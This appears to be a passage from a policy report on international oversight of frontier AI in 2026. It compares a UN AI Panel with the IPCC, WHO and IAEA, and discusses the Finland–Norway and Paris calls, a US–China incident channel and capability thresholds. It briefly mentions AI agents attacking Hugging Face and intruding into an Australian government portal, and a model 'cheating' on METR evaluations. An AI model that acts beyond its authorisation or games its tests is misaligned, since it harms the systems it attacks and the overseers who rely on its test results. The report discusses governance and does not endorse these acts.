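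States sometimes oppose a text for reasons that have little to do with its subject. On the day of the Russian draft, the Second Committee also voted on a text about sand and dust storms. The United States was one of three countries to vote against it, objecting that it referred to meetings in Tehran.

States may also distrust the experts involved. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its membership because of the Russian expert, who, according to the Ukrainian representative, had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Full public disclosure of the members' interests might have changed Ukraine's vote, though a study of AI agents would not have.

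The objections therefore need different answers. Money for travel and training might win over Zambia. Published rules of procedure might satisfy the UK. Complaints about monopoly come partly from major powers that would like the monopoly themselves. Wider access to models would probably not satisfy them, but it would probably satisfy the developing countries that make the same complaint.

Evidence still matters. A government that expected a catastrophe within two years would surely tolerate a UN committee to prevent it. One that sees international oversight as a heavy burden needs a higher probability of danger before accepting it, as with the three states in the previous section. Some sovereignty objections are probably also judgements that the danger is not yet serious enough to justify oversight, although diplomats don't describe them that way.

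### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious comparison, because its 195 member governments approve its scientific findings. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, usually for a week or more and often through the night. The scientists attend and can block any change that they say contradicts the chapters.

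Governments have approved every major climate assessment since 1990, although the toy calculation implies that they should almost never agree. The central finding also became much stronger over time. In 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed a sentence about human influence on the climate, and the delegates tried many adjectives before settling on "discernible". In 2001, governments agreed that most recent warming was "likely" due to greenhouse gases. They strengthened this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021, with Saudi Arabia still a member, they accepted as "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet.

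*A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, a 2016 paper by Katharine Mach and colleagues, compared drafts with final versions and found that government review generally made the summaries longer. Delegates ask for definitions, caveats and explanations, many of which make the text more precise but also harder to read.

The worst case was in Berlin in 2014, when governments reviewing a summary on how to limit climate change cut figures that grouped countries by income, because such charts imply who should pay. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had removed almost 75% of the text in his section of the summary. Any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable was cut. The full chapter kept all of the material, although few ministers read the full chapters.

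### Does consensus dilute findings or bind governments to them?

Critics of the IPCC argue that a process like this leads to conclusions weak enough for everyone to accept. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues found in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as the loss of Arctic sea ice, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". But they blamed scientists' own habits of caution more than governments. The 40 members of the AI Panel could make the same mistake even with no diplomats involved. Ressa's remark about the floor described roughly this problem.

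Defenders of consensus reply that a weaker statement every government supports is worth more than a stronger one that most ignore. The International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change gives this argument some support. The court relied mainly on the IPCC's reports and noted that the states before it agreed these were the best available science, so lawyers had to argue about states' duties rather than whether the planet was warming.

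Approving a report's summary binds governments less than defenders of the practice suggest, however. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. Governments can evidently approve findings and still distance themselves from them when accepting them becomes burdensome.

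Berlin and the "unequivocal" finding also suggest that delegates dilute findings most when those findings implicate particular countries. They accepted increasingly strong statements about warming because these didn't single out any country, but they cut material that did. The most useful findings about AI mostly do single out countries. A sentence such as "developers choose which test results governments see" concerns a handful of companies in two countries, and both countries have strong reasons to soften it. Line-by-line approval would probably leave the AI Panel with strong general statements about risk but remove the details that a regulator could use.

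It also took governments 26 years to get from "discernible" to "unequivocal", and people assessing AI agents can't assume they have that long. For now, the Panel is better off keeping governments away from the text, even though this makes the text easier for them to disown. Government approval might not have won over the most important objector, because the United States voted against the Panel five months before it published any findings.

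### Confidence levels and recorded dissent

States that disagree about how sure to be can still agree on a statement of confidence. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Two governments that would argue at length over whether AI agents "will" break their instructions might both accept that some very likely already do, with low confidence about how often.

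Probability terms such as "likely" need numerical ranges beside them. David Budescu and colleagues showed in 2009 that ordinary readers interpret the IPCC's terms as much closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and that printing the range next to the term helps. For many AI dangers, there is no data to support a range, and inventing one would be worse than giving none. The Panel could still follow its Swedish critics' suggestion and rate its confidence in each finding without giving a probability.

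Recording dissent deals more directly with a state that is determined to object. The IPCC's rules allow a report to set out differing views when governments can't reach consensus, so one state can't simply suppress a finding. Political bodies have done the same. At the G20 summit in Hamburg in 2017, the leaders' declaration noted that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and the other members called the agreement irreversible. Naming the one dissenter and stating what the other 19 members supported was much more informative than a vague paragraph that all 20 could support.

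Letting states add a footnote whenever they want one risks making dissent too easy. States would have less reason to compromise, and a text with 40 footnotes would reflect little agreement.

### Voting and smaller groups

States that can't reach consensus can sometimes change the rule that requires it. The weapons convention allows a majority of its parties, 65 or more, to call a negotiating conference open to every state, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out. If most of the roughly 100 countries that want binding rules are parties, there are probably enough of them to call one. But Russia and the United States could still refuse to join the resulting treaty.

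In 1996, after consensus talks on landmines had produced only weak rules, Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. Although the United States, Russia and China never joined, the treaty greatly reduced the trade in landmines and helped clear millions of them. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

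A coalition on AI would face a harder version of the same problem. Countries that give up landmines can destroy their own stocks regardless of what Russia does, but countries that agree a frontier model is dangerous can't inspect it unless the company that owns it or that company's government lets them. The 22 countries that signed September's declaration can declare what they want, but a text signed only by the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading models.

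A vote shows which states object but little about why. The 57 states that opposed Russia's draft included some that dislike the Panel and many that strongly support it. The General Assembly could get better information by asking governments to state in writing, for each of a few main Panel findings, whether they dispute it and on what evidence. If the United States accepted that nobody can guarantee an agent's obedience and objected only to hearing it from the UN, other governments would know to stop arguing with it about the science and look for a different forum.

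## What happens after a body finds danger

A finding does not by itself lead to action, even when no state disputes it. The UN Panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack obliged no government or company to act. Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement of strong support on 21 September 2026, the day the brief came out, and encouraged experts at AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX.

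The Secretary-General has one stronger tool, Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets him bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He used it over the war in Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The Council was already due to discuss AI two days after the brief, so invoking the article would have added little.

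### The call led by Finland and Norway

Also on 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Both the statement and the brief responded to the events of the summer. The statement can't have been a response to the brief, since leaders don't agree on a text in a few hours.

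The statement asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

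The statement launched with 22 signatories representing 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission. News reports often counted 22 countries, and a day after the launch Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The countries spanned several regions and included Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

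The statement has two weaknesses. Only a law can make a company's tests mandatory, and the statement includes no call for one. It also includes no capability thresholds. Guterres welcomed the initiative and noted the idea of an institution, but he did not propose one himself.

Its two sponsors don't fully agree on what the institution should be. Stubb told Politico he would prefer something like the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He also said he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused.

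The main follow-up came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and online. France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting "Paris call". All but France had backed the September statement. Ten companies also signed, according to a list from the Canadian prime minister's office reported in Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). They included OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier.

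The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

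The Paris call addresses AI companies more directly than the September statement did, but it drops the most ambitious proposal, a new international institution. Macron listed its priorities as independent assessment, shared alerts and the accountability of developers. By early December, there was no public sign that UN members had begun negotiating a new institution. Britain, which joined the Paris meeting without signing the call, wants AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, so Støre's request may be met before Stubb's.

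### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have chosen to deal with each other directly. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version has the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI" (both texts are in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

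The difference in names is probably harmless, but neither text defines an "incident", which matters more. In remarks that the US Treasury released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. He gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

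There is no public sign that anyone has used the channel, and it does not seem to have existed in mid-November. Ordinary diplomats could have passed on an alert without anyone announcing it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent getting into computers in the US or China without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. These two tests would produce very different numbers of alerts. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. The reported intrusion into an Australian government portal would meet neither if the channel covers only harm in the US and China.

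Triolo also said that each government would first need a law or rule requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the US government might not learn of an incident and so couldn't warn China. Even a reporting rule would not have produced an alert during the July attack, because OpenAI discovered its role only about a week later.

When one government calls another about a danger, someone has to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The declined call supports the argument by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

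Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said at the time that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The United States appears more willing to accept a direct channel with China than an institution with 193 members.

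### How a threshold could trigger a meeting

An institution that convenes states needs rules on who measures, who declares that a threshold has been crossed, how soon states meet and what they may do. For example, the threshold could be crossed when an AI agent takes control of a well-defended test network without human help in at least half of its attempts. The developer would have to report any result close to that level. Two national institutes would then repeat the test on the same version of the model. If they confirmed the result, states would meet within a week.

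At the meeting, states could share the information defenders need, ask the developer's government to delay the release, or take the matter to the Security Council. Only the Council could make a decision that binds them all, and any of its permanent members could veto it.

The hardest choice is who decides that the threshold has been crossed. If a score triggers the meeting automatically, nobody can pressure an official to stay silent, but the score may be wrong or out of date. An official with expert advisers can use judgement, but that discretion gives others a reason to apply pressure. A vote among governments has the most political weight but will usually be the slowest option.

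False alarms would be common even with a good test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 400 models and 20 of them are above the danger threshold. A test that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 380 produces 18 correct alarms and 38 false ones. If a second, independent and equally accurate test has to confirm each alarm, about 16 correct alarms and 4 false ones remain, but the number of missed dangerous models rises from 2 to about 4.

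A false alarm wastes a few days of diplomats' time if it leads only to a meeting, but it could cost a company billions if it leads to an automatic ban. Under the rule described earlier for deciding when to act, states should therefore need much less evidence to meet than to restrict a model. Under proposals that use the same threshold for both steps, states will either hold too few meetings or ban too many harmless models.

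### Two existing procedures

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the IAEA already turn technical findings into international action.

| Step | Health emergency (WHO) | Nuclear breach (IAEA) | Dangerous AI capability (mostly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises it | The affected country, or the WHO after other reports | Inspectors | The developer |
| Who assesses it | An emergency committee of outside experts | The agency's staff and Director General | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
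| Who declares it | The WHO's Director-General | A board of 35 governments, by vote | The developer |
| What follows | Non-binding recommendations | A demand to comply and a report to the Security Council | Whatever the developer's policy or national law provides |

The WHO declares that something is dangerous, whether or not anybody has done wrong, while the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken a promise. States have made no treaty promise about how capable an AI model may be. A body built on Stubb's nuclear model would therefore need a treaty before its board could find anybody in breach, but one built on the health model could start without a treaty.

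#### The health emergency committee

Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak, then 24 hours to notify the WHO if it could be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask the country to verify reports from other sources. Its Director-General then asks a committee of outside experts for advice, and the affected country can present its case to them.

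The World Health Organization's emergency committee only advises the Director-General. In July 2022, nine of its members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The temporary recommendations he issues during an emergency expire after three months unless he renews them, and no country has to follow them.

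The worst delay was over Ebola in West Africa. The outbreak became public in March 2014, but the WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. The outbreak went on to kill more than 11,000. Internal emails published by the Associated Press the next year showed senior officials worrying that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

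The delay over Covid-19 was much shorter. The committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020, and Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January. Independent reviewers thought in 2021 that he could have declared it a week earlier. An earlier declaration would have helped only the governments that were ready to act on it, and the reviewers found that many spent February waiting to see what would happen.

The 2009 swine flu is the usual example of a false alarm. The WHO declared an emergency in April, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine for a disease that turned out milder than they had feared. Critics noted that some scientists who advised the WHO on flu had received money from drug companies. The WHO had also kept most committee members' names secret to protect them from pressure, and this secrecy made the suspicion worse.

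An official review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. Later estimates put first-year deaths at between 150,000 and 575,000, so calling it a "false alarm" is harsh. An AI committee would face the same suspicion of commercial influence, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. It should publish its members' names and interests before it raises its first alarm.

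#### The nuclear agency's board

The IAEA's inspectors provide the evidence, but the governments on its board decide how to act on it. In November 2024 the board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report on Iran's unexplained nuclear material. He delivered the report at the end of May 2025. On 12 June the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to cooperate fully since 2019. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The board said the matter raised questions for the Security Council but put off a formal report to the Council.

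Israel bombed Iran the next day. It had prepared the attack long before, so the vote probably didn't cause it, but Iranian officials accused Grossi of paving the way for it. France, Germany and Britain condemned threats against him. The finding was meant to get answers from Iran, but Iran soon suspended cooperation with his inspectors.

People also read more into the vote than it contained. It was about Iran's failure to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites, much of it old. A few days later, Grossi said his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. An AI institution could easily run into the same confusion. If it found that a company had failed to report a test result, headlines would probably present this, wrongly, as a finding that the company's model was dangerous.

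The June vote came less than two weeks after Grossi's report, but the procedure can be very slow. An opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and voted to report it to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. The process took more than four years, long enough for several generations of frontier models to be released and become obsolete.

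Some of that time was spent giving Iran a chance to explain itself and winning votes. The 2006 vote was 27 to 3, with Russia and China in favour, and it led to sanctions that both countries supported. An earlier vote with fewer countries in favour might have achieved less.

### Objections to AI thresholds

Capabilities may be too hard to measure to serve as a trigger. If the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall above or below it depending on how METR scored cheating in the results described earlier. States would then have to negotiate over the scoring rule while the model was already in use.

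Supporters of thresholds can reply that states should fix the scoring rule in advance, and that a rough measure is good enough to call a meeting. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to count, but it measures effort more than danger, and a smaller, well-trained model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold. The Act therefore also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a model that worries them. The supporters' reply justifies using a threshold to call a meeting, but not to impose an automatic ban.

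Developers set most thresholds themselves, and a company can move its own threshold when a model gets close to it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds before the next one, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris summit produced none. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025 before she became the Panel's co-chair, asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December.

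Supporters answer that the companies' thresholds are a useful first draft, since the companies know their models best, and that outsiders can take over the measuring. This is reasonable, but a developer would have even more reason to skip a test if a high score could draw a response from 193 governments, and the Paris call has no penalty for a missing result.

The last objection is that a state may ignore the result. The clearest case is North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 even though the IAEA's board had reported it to the Security Council in 1993. In early 2020, dozens of countries also restricted travel against the WHO's advice.

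One option is to change what happens when states can't agree. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions were to return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. France, Germany and Britain used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the disagreement continued even though neither country could veto the sanctions. A similar rule for AI would also require the United States to accept it in advance for its own companies, which is hard to imagine at the moment.

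Other governments can act on a finding within their own borders. If an institution found that an American model had crossed a threshold, the European Commission could investigate and restrict its sale in the EU, and a hospital in Kenya could decline to install it. This would put real pressure on a company that wants foreign customers. It would do much less about a model that a company or an army uses only internally, because foreign governments might not know it exists.
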